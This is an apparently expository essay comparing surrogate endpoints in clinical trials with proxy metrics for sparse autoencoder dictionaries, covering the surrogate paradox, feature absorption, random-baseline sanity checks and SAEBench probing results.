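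Interferon nearly doubled the odds of later vision loss (odds ratio 1.93). After adjustment for vision at six months, the ratio fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant, which is consistent with the treatment having no further effect once the surrogate is known. But 190 patients are too few to distinguish 1.44 from 1, and a smaller trial would have been even less likely to find a significant effect. A non-significant result therefore can't validate a surrogate, although a significant one can show that a surrogate is bad.

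Other statisticians had therefore proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and $\beta_S$ is that effect after adjusting for the surrogate. For the eye trial, using logarithms of the odds ratios, the share of the effect explained by the surrogate is $1 - 0.36/0.66 = 0.45$. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35, so the true share could be anything from none of the effect to all of it. With ten times as many patients, the interval would still have run from 0.22 to 0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that a precise estimate requires precise knowledge of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, which would make the surrogate unnecessary.

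One could instead use biology to argue for the criterion. Fleming and Powers say this would take a thorough understanding of how the disease causes harm and of everything the treatment does, intended or not. They think researchers rarely have that understanding.

Meeting the criterion isn't quite enough either. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* proves that when a marker meets it, a treatment that affects the outcome must also affect the marker, but a treatment can affect the marker without affecting the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example in which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at a marker's low, middle and high levels have a bad outcome. Without treatment, 10% of patients are at the low level, 60% at the middle and 30% at the high. With treatment, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The treatment changes the marker, yet 56% of patients have a bad outcome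 either way, because the harm from having more patients at the high level cancels the benefit from having more at the low level.

An average benefit can also hide harm to individuals. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed a case that meets Prentice's criterion. In this case, the treatment never worsens anyone's marker, and a better marker never hurts anyone. The treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but it makes 23.5% of patients worse off. Ma, Yin and colleagues mention warfarin as a real parallel, since it prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding.

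### Association between patients and between trials

Buyse and Molenberghs suggested replacing the proportion explained with two separate measures. Their model for continuous measurements shows why they needed two. For patient $i$,

$$S_i = \mu_S + \alpha Z_i + \varepsilon_{Si}$$

$$T_i = \mu_T + \beta Z_i + \varepsilon_{Ti}$$

where $\alpha$ is the treatment's effect on the marker and $\beta$ its effect on the outcome. The $\varepsilon$ terms are each patient's deviation from the average of their treatment group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two deviations. This $\rho$ measures the individual-level association, or how well the marker predicts the outcome among patients on the same treatment. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ relates the treatment's two effects to each other.

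In these equations, $\rho$ does not constrain the ratio. Suppose $\rho = 1$, so that the marker perfectly predicts which patients in each group will do best. The treatment could still have $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, raising everyone's marker and worsening everyone's outcome. If both measurements are on a standardised scale, Prentice's criterion requires $\beta = \rho\alpha$. This cannot be established from data on untreated patients alone, because it depends on the treatment's effects.

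A single trial gives one value of $\alpha$ and one of $\beta$, which is not enough to tell whether the next treatment will have the same ratio. Researchers therefore collect many randomised trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome. They usually report this trial-level association as an R².

A marker can predict how individual patients will do but be nearly useless for predicting whether a treatment will help them. When patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no tumour left, which oncologists call a pathological complete response. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the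 trial-level R² was 0.03, so knowing how much a treatment raised the response rate was almost no help in predicting whether it would prevent those events. Some oncologists still argued that the association between patients justified using the marker, a claim that Buyse and colleagues call unfounded.

Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate for overall survival in early breast cancer with high levels of the protein HER2. The correlation between the two was 0.90 at the patient level, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 across eight trials with 21,480 patients, after excluding one outlying trial. Disease-free survival can also be measured much sooner, since a fifth of these patients relapse or die within about six years, while it takes 13 years for a fifth to die.

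A good predictor can fail at the trial level because the treatment affects the outcome directly, as with the invented drug. It can also fail because of confounding, in which some other factor influences both the marker and the outcome. For example, patients with less aggressive cancers may both respond to drugs and live longer, even if the response doesn't cause their survival. Randomisation doesn't solve this, because it makes the treatment groups comparable but not the patients with good and bad markers.

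Confounding can produce the surrogate paradox even if the drug acts only through the marker. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an invented example about antiarrhythmic drugs with two kinds of patient, whom doctors can't tell apart:

- For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance that the arrhythmia is suppressed from 2% to 99%. But they hardly need it, since 98% survive without suppression and 99% with it.
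- For the other 30%, the drug lowers the chance of suppression from 98% to 79%. These patients all die without suppression, and 98% survive with it.

The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed arrhythmia from 31% to 93%, and suppression improves survival by 30 percentage points on average. Yet survival falls from 97% to 93%, because the drug suppresses arrhythmia in patients who would survive anyway but not in some who need suppression to survive.

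Doctors can also weaken the association by acting on the marker. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, patients on a drug with a low response rate may survive as long as those on a drug with a higher one. Effective later treatments can have a similar effect. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² for progression-free survival was 0.98 in ten trials from a time when patients had few options after their first treatment, but 0.46 in a more recent analysis of 22 trials. This may be why the Institute for Progress and the review of colorectal surrogates disagree about that marker.

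A high R² describes only past treatments under past medical practice. It doesn't prove that the marker causes the outcome, and a drug with a new mechanism may not follow the same pattern. For blood pressure, the FDA's advisers saw trials covering about 500,000 patients in total. The analysts had checked several drug classes separately because each class might have its own side effects.

### What would rule the paradox out?

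Statisticians have looked for conditions under which an improvement in the marker guarantees that the treatment doesn't worsen the outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a common set of three conditions. Let $S^1$ and $T^1$ be the marker and outcome a patient would have with the treatment, and $S^0$ and $T^0$ those without it, with higher values better.

- Higher marker values always go with better outcomes, in both groups: $P(T^z > t \mid S^z = s)$ increases with $s$.
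- The treatment improves the marker across its whole range and not just on average: $P(S^1 > s) \ge P(S^0 > s)$ for every $s$.
- At any given marker level, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: $P(T^1 > t \mid S^1 = s) \ge P(T^0 > t \mid S^0 = s)$ for every $s$.

These requirements are demanding. The invented heart drug violates the requirement of equal or better outcomes at each marker level. So does the drug in the example with two kinds of patient, although it has no side effects. In that example, 97% of patients whose arrhythmia persists survive without the drug and only 10% survive with it, because most patients whose arrhythmia persists on the drug are the ones who needed it suppressed.

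When doctors measure a marker repeatedly, the conditions have to hold at every time point. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that these conditions "are not, by any means, trivial".

The conditions can also fail when the treatment is beneficial. If the invented drug added 1 point to mortality instead of 5, treated patients would still do worse at each marker level, but total mortality would fall from 5.2% to 3.8%. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for ruling out the paradox, so a violation doesn't show that it has occurred.

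A more basic difficulty is that researchers can test the full set only in a trial that measured the true endpoint. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, call the result arguably irrelevant, because by then everyone knows whether the treatment helped. Researchers need the guarantee for the next trial, where they measure only the marker. To apply it there, they must assume that the relation between marker and outcome stays the same with a different drug and different patients.

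Yin and colleagues require less data. When the marker and outcome each have two values, they use outcomes from untreated patients in an earlier study and only marker data from the new trial. They initially assume that the drug affects the outcome only through the marker. The paradox then cannot occur if the marker's causal effect on the outcome exceeds a calculable threshold.

That threshold can be very high. With the invented figures for extra beats, suppression would have to raise yearly survival by about 40 percentage points. The most it could add is 25 points, because three quarters of all untreated patients survive the year despite having many extra beats. The drug could never pass this test, even if it had no side effects. The problem is likely to arise wherever bad outcomes are rare, which is also where researchers most want a surrogate.

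Newer methods only measure the risk that a marker will misjudge a treatment. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without a treatment, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, score a marker by its worst performance across the ways in which those two outcomes could be related. The score shrinks towards zero when the data cannot rule out hidden harm. To apply it to a new population, they assume that patients would respond as those with the same baseline characteristics did in the original trial.

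Hsiao and Parast instead estimate the probability of harm in a new trial. From several completed trials, they learn the typical curve relating marker to outcome in each treatment group, and how much that curve varies between trials. They then draw many plausible curves for the new trial, use each to simulate the missing outcomes, and count how often the treatment is harmful. The method allows the new trial to differ from the old ones, but only about as much as the old ones differed from each other.

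## Can a dictionary score well without finding the model's features?

Some treatments improve a marker without acting on the disease. The proxy metrics for dictionaries can fail in the same way, perhaps more easily, because training directly optimises sparsity and reconstruction, whatever the latents represent. The automated interpretability score isn't part of the loss, but a latent can still score well by being easy to describe, even if it doesn't match anything the model has learned.

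### Sparsity and feature absorption

Suppose a language model has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, with directions $m$ and $p$ of length 1 at right angles to each other. The activation is $m + p$ on the word "pig", where both features are present, and just $m$ on words for other mammals. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both latents fire on "pig".

Another dictionary can do the same job with fewer active latents. Its "pig" latent has the diagonal direction $(m + p)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $m + p$ exactly. The "mammal" latent can then stay silent on pigs. In a text with 100 mammal words, 20 of them "pig", the two dictionaries compare as follows:

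| | Faithful dictionary | Rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Times the "mammal" latent fires | 100 | 80 |
| Times the "pig" latent fires | 20 | 20 |
| Total firings | 120 | 100 |
| Summed strengths | 120 | 108 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The rival dictionary reconstructs just as well with a lower L0 and a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. But anyone who uses its "mammal" latent to find texts about mammals will miss all the ones about pigs.

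Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They proved that it lowers the loss when one feature fires only alongside a more general one, and they reproduced it in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but when one fired only alongside another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

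They also found it in real dictionaries. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, but it does not fire on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction aligns only about a fifth as well with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that component. Switching off the second latent made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

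Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A high L0 doesn't solve the problem, because first-letter latents tended to fire on the wrong words in the least sparse dictionaries, whereas they tended to miss many words in the sparsest ones.

The other two proxies don't reliably detect the problem either. In a comparison of architectures by Karvonen and colleagues, discussed in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every architecture but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka autoencoder. In that design, the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself, so a specialised latent later in the dictionary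 cannot replace a general one in the first part. In a first-letter test, this design cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. A researcher choosing on reconstruction alone would therefore have picked the other design, despite its higher absorption.

The interpretability score is poor at detecting exceptions to a latent's description because the test uses only passages where the latent fires and random passages. If a latent fires on mammals other than pigs, a passage about pigs will appear in the test only by chance, so "mammals" will usually pass as an accurate description.

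In the extreme case, pursuing sparsity leads to a dictionary with a separate latent for every word in every context. Exactly one latent would be active on each token, the reconstruction would be perfect, and each latent could have a simple description, such as "the word 'pig' in a recipe". All three proxies would be close to their best values, but the dictionary would only be an index of the text. It would have no "mammal" latent and nothing to show that the model treats pigs and horses alike. There are too many contexts to train such a dictionary, but a researcher who keeps widening a dictionary and lowering L0 is moving towards it.

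### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

To check whether a dictionary has found the true features, researchers need data whose features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such data by drawing 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and adding up a few of them for each artificial activation:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i \, c_i \, f_i$$

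Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. The researchers gave each autoencoder every advantage, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. (The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

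In the simpler setting, every feature was equally likely to be active. The TopK architecture, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. Three others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features.

The more realistic setting had a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, as language models seem to have. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not distinguish TopK from the other three.

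The features they did recover were almost all among the most frequent. Failing to represent a feature that fires with probability $p$ and strength $c$ adds roughly $pc^2$ to the average squared error. In this test, the most common features fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about 3 in a million, so missing one of the most common adds about 20,000 times as much error as missing one of the rarest at the same strength. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. Learning the rest therefore reduces the error very little. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a particular dangerous subject.

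Frequency can't explain the result in the simpler setting, where all features were equally common. The likely reason there is that 3,200 directions are so many for 100 dimensions that wrong directions can also add up to a close approximation of a vector. The best match for a given vector among 3,200 random directions will typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and subtracting that component removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the best match for what remains, leaves only about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$. By this rough estimate, a random dictionary could explain about 90% of the variance with 20 active latents.

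Matching Pursuit autoencoders can search like this because they pick latents one after another, whereas an ordinary autoencoder chooses all its latents in one pass. In *SynthSAEBench*, a larger benchmark with artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that Matching Pursuit autoencoders exploit the overlap between features to improve their reconstruction without learning the features.

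The weak point of the test by Korznikov and colleagues is that their features are independent, whereas those of a language model are surely correlated. They argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. This time they measured recovery by the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent:

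| Architecture | Explained variance, 20 active latents | Recovery, 20 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents | Recovery, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Most architectures in the table combine high explained variance with low recovery, which Korznikov and colleagues say confirms their findings. But explained variance also ranks the four architectures much as recovery does. With 20 active latents the two rankings are identical, and with 100 they differ only in the order of two architectures that are nearly tied. Four architectures are too few to prove much, but a metric that can't guarantee a dictionary has found the features may still help in choosing between dictionaries.

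In real models, an autoencoder can also raise its explained variance by representing directions that hardly affect the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an ordinary autoencoder that used 593 latents near a single high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction had almost no effect on the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used two latents there.

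### Interpretable latents from random directions

To test the metrics on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with handicapped ones. If a metric reflects what a dictionary has learned about the model's features, they reasoned, a dictionary that can't learn them should score much worse. They used three handicaps:

- A frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction that never changes.
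- A frozen encoder has random weights, so what each latent responds to is largely fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and training may move them as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained all the dictionaries on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 latents, and the Llama dictionaries had 131,072.

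For the interpretability scores, they sampled 200 latents per dictionary at Gemma's layer 12. Their version of the test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen counterpart 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the dictionaries with restricted training had quite abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

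Korznikov and colleagues also used RAVEL, a causal editing test. It measures whether changing a few latents can alter one fact in the model without disturbing others. For example:

1. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Paris and encodes the activation at "Paris" with the sparse autoencoder.
2. The program replaces some of the latents' values with those from "Tokyo". A mask, trained for the purpose, determines which ones.
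3. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, and the model continues from there.
4. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. At Gemma's layer 12, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73.

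The paper's abstract concludes that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures take the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on every metric. The 0.69 for probing came from a fully frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

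### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it leaves a latent a lot of room to learn. Let $r$ be its random starting direction and $f$ a true feature. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in so large a space two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The latent can then move to

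$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has length 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the starting point is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with the true feature is 0.6, about 30 times what chance would typically give. A latent with the luckiest start could reach about 0.67, because the best of 73,728 random starting points would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature.

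Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent exactly matching a given true feature is below one in $10^{315}$. The chance is so low because the latent would have to start with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the feature. The calculation doesn't rule out a latent that points partly towards the feature. A cosine similarity of 0.6 would count as a failure to recover the feature in their synthetic test, but it is far higher than a random direction would give.

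They did test stricter limits, using BatchTopK at Gemma's layer 12 with an L0 of 160. The second column below shows how close a latent can get to a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest possible cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
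| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

This answers part of the objection. At a limit of 0.95, a latent's direction can move very little, yet the editing score is only 0.04 below the ordinary dictionary's. When the directions can't move at all, the score drops to 0.56. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, so the frozen decoder loses nearly three quarters of the ordinary dictionary's advantage over doing nothing. On this test, learned directions matter, although small adjustments provide most of the benefit.

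Explained variance also falls sharply. Korznikov and colleagues raised it somewhat by drawing the random directions to match the spread of real activations, but a frozen JumpReLU decoder still reached only 0.58, compared with 0.85 with ordinary training. Reconstruction therefore does distinguish learned directions from fully random ones.

On probing, however, the frozen decoder did slightly better than any of the soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Another reason is that the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, not on the decoder's directions, so a frozen decoder is a weak test of those two metrics. A frozen encoder is a better test. The dictionary with a frozen encoder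 scored 0.64 on probing, against 0.72 for the ordinary dictionary, and most of its latents had interpretability scores below 0.7.

The word "match" is also too strong for other reasons. Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary three times and compared the ordinary ones with the handicapped ones across both models. The ordinary dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With five latents per probe, the gap to the best handicapped dictionary was 3 to 8%. These percentages understate the difference because guessing scores 0.5. At Gemma's layer 12, for example, BatchTopK scored 0.85 and its best handicapped version 0.80, so the handicap removed about 15% of what the probe achieved above guessing.

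By contrast, the interpretability comparison uses a single training run of each dictionary, at one layer of one model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks of this kind too noisy to tell architectures apart, so a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence about which dictionary is better. The comparison does show that strongly restricting a dictionary's directions doesn't greatly lower its score.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* contains the closest thing to a published reply. The survey accepts that a dictionary can score high with little change in its directions, but points out that the unfrozen parts still learn. It also notes that the editing results are informative at only one of the three layers. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, both ordinary and handicapped dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.54, about what an edit that did nothing would score. The near-tie there is therefore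 not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

The survey's best counterexample is a test by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, an early language model. In sentences where two people appear and one gives something to the other, the model has to work out who receives it, and researchers already know a good deal about how it does this. The test checks whether editing a few latents has the same effect as inserting an activation from a different sentence. A dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones, so a demanding enough test can distinguish them.

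Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because of how training normally proceeds. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, against a final value of 0.86, while most directions had barely moved. They suspect that autoencoders get most of their performance from tiny adjustments to random directions. But directions can keep improving after reconstruction levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small model trained on arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the directions found by separate training runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 further passes. Stopping at the plateau would have produced a dictionary with good reconstruction but directions that another run would not reproduce.

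On artificial data, training does move a dictionary's directions towards the true features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started another learning method from a trained TopK decoder, which had a match of 0.87 to the true features, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary. The advantage was smaller for two other architectures.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each metric. This takes little compute, about 12 hours on one graphics card per dictionary.

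### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Another way to test the metrics is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which can't have learned any concepts. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for each token, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

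The main measure was a variant of the interpretability score, in which the judge sees highlighted tokens and decides whether the latent really fires on them. In many settings, random models scored about as well as trained ones, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

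The latents suggest why the scores are so high. One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. A judge can easily predict when such a latent will fire, but it represents a word, not a concept. Even a random network gives the same word a consistent pattern of activity, and the autoencoder can pick up that pattern, so its dictionary partly indexes the text.

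Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Some latents from the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. These are better candidates for learned concepts than single-word latents, but an average interpretability score doesn't distinguish between the two.

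These results support only a limited conclusion. An autoencoder that finds single words in a random network may be describing that network correctly, because single words are all there is to find in it. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that dictionaries for trained models contain only single-word features. An earlier version of their paper had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

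Other measures can distinguish trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained dictionaries several times with different random seeds and counted the latents that reappeared. Dictionaries for a trained GPT-2 had a large stable set of latents, but for a random GPT-2 most latents changed from run to run, though their interpretability scores could still be high.

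Models that play board games provide another check, since the position on the board is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a test of how well single latents identify properties of the position in a model trained on chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, and those for a random model scored 0.11. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a special case, because each word is rare and already has a meaning, so even a random network passes on something interpretable. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't correspond to any one symbol in the game record.

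### Do people agree with the automated scores?

The automated scores could also be wrong because the language model judging them is poor at the task. The few published comparisons with human judges are small but mostly reassuring.

The most direct comparison of human and automated scoring is in *C$^{2}$R* (2026), where three people repeated the standard procedure on 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. Their predictions agreed with those of the automated judge, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.74. Agreement can be high despite the lower correlation because most test passages are random ones on which the latent doesn't activate, and those are easy to agree about. Each latent also has only about 15 passages, so a single disagreement shifts its score by about 7 percentage points.

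A high percentage of agreement can be misleading. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared people with an automated judge on a related task, explaining which parts of a model handle which text. The people and the judge agreed in 86% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.60. Kappa between two people was lower, at 0.49, so the judge's errors may be no worse than human ones.

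Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, left out the written descriptions. They showed a judge five short passages, four of which activated the latent, and asked which one did not. Across 56 latents from a small language model, human accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85. People chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and generally did better than Claude. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose, so the test should be repeated with people who have no stake in the result.

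*From Input to Output* (2026) also gives some evidence on descriptions of a latent's effect on a model's output, which the standard score ignores. Two researchers who couldn't see the automated scores judged whether such descriptions were plausible for 40 latents. One agreed with the automated pass or fail on 38 latents, and the other on 37.

So the automated scores seem to be a fair, if rough, estimate of how understandable people would find the latents. But a more accurate judge would not solve the problem Heap and colleagues found, because a person would also easily recognise a latent that fires on the word "trainers".

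## Do better proxy scores bring better probing?

Researchers use probes, the simple classifiers that detect a property of a text, to find out what a model represents, and a company could use them to watch for harmful requests. The usual kind is logistic regression on the model's own activations, which turns an activation $x$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training on labelled texts sets the probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$. The probe is called dense because it gives every entry of the activation a weight. A sparse probe instead uses only a small number $k$ of a dictionary's latents. If the dictionary has a latent for positive reviews, a probe with $k = 1$ should recognise them well.

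### How sparse probing works

The experimenter first has to pick the $k$ latents. The standard way is to compare how strongly each latent fires, on average, on texts with the property and texts without it:

$$d_i = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|} \sum_{j \in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|} \sum_{j \in T_0} z_{ji} \right|$$

Here $z_{ji}$ is the strength of latent $i$ on text $j$, $T_1$ is the set of training texts with the property, and $T_0$ is the set without it. Suppose one latent averages 2.0 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones, while another averages 5.0 and 4.8. The differences are 1.9 and 0.2, so the experimenter picks the first latent even though it fires less strongly. The experimenter then trains a logistic regression on the $k$ latents with the largest differences.

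The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With plenty of clean data, a dense probe should be hard to beat. The hope is that sparse probes are less likely to learn irrelevant patterns when data is scarce or noisy. A dense probe trained on 20 reviews might rely on their length or punctuation, whereas a probe restricted to a single latent for positive reviews could not.

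The version that Karvonen and colleagues built for SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising a person's profession from a biography, the language of a speech and the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The program averages each latent's strength over the tokens of a text, then trains probes with one, two and five latents. Most published comparisons use the one-latent probes.

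### Over 200 dictionaries in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries, covering seven architectures, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained all the dictionaries for a given language model on the same data in the same order, so differences in the dictionaries' scores should come mostly from their design.

Two of SAEBench's eight metrics, loss recovered and the automated interpretability score, are the familiar proxies. The others are sparse probing, feature absorption, the RAVEL editing test, an unlearning test, and two tests of whether a dictionary keeps concepts separate.

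The first separation test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The experimenter sets the 20 latents most closely tied to gender to zero and checks how well the classifier can then tell professors from nurses in a balanced set of texts. The score is

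$$S = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

where $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is that of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5. The second test, targeted probe perturbation, zeroes the latents tied to one class, such as dentists, and checks that the probe for dentists gets worse while the probes for other professions don't.

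The Matryoshka architecture is the clearest case of a proxy leading to the wrong choice of dictionary. At an L0 below 100, it ranks fifth of seven on reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. But in the usual range of L0, it has the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, editing, sparse probing and both separation tests. Its lead often disappears above an L0 of 200. It also has no lead in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because a model that small represents concepts like profession only weakly.

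Changing the width or the L0 also moves the metrics in different directions:

| Metric | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Interpretability score | Better | Often worse |
| Sparse probing | Little change | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse for most architectures | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse in the largest dictionaries | Better |
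| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that widening a dictionary splits concepts into narrower latents, so no small group of latents covers a whole concept. They saw similar trends in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind with dictionaries of up to a million latents. A wide dictionary would therefore score better on both proxies even when the goal is to remove a concept cleanly. No single L0 is best for every task, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

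Probing scores differ little across dictionary architectures, widths and L0 values, and Chanin's audit found several of the suite's metrics noisy. The best single-latent probes came from wide ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200. Nobody would have chosen these dictionaries by the usual proxies, because ReLU has the worst reconstruction of the architectures and most researchers consider only lower L0 values.

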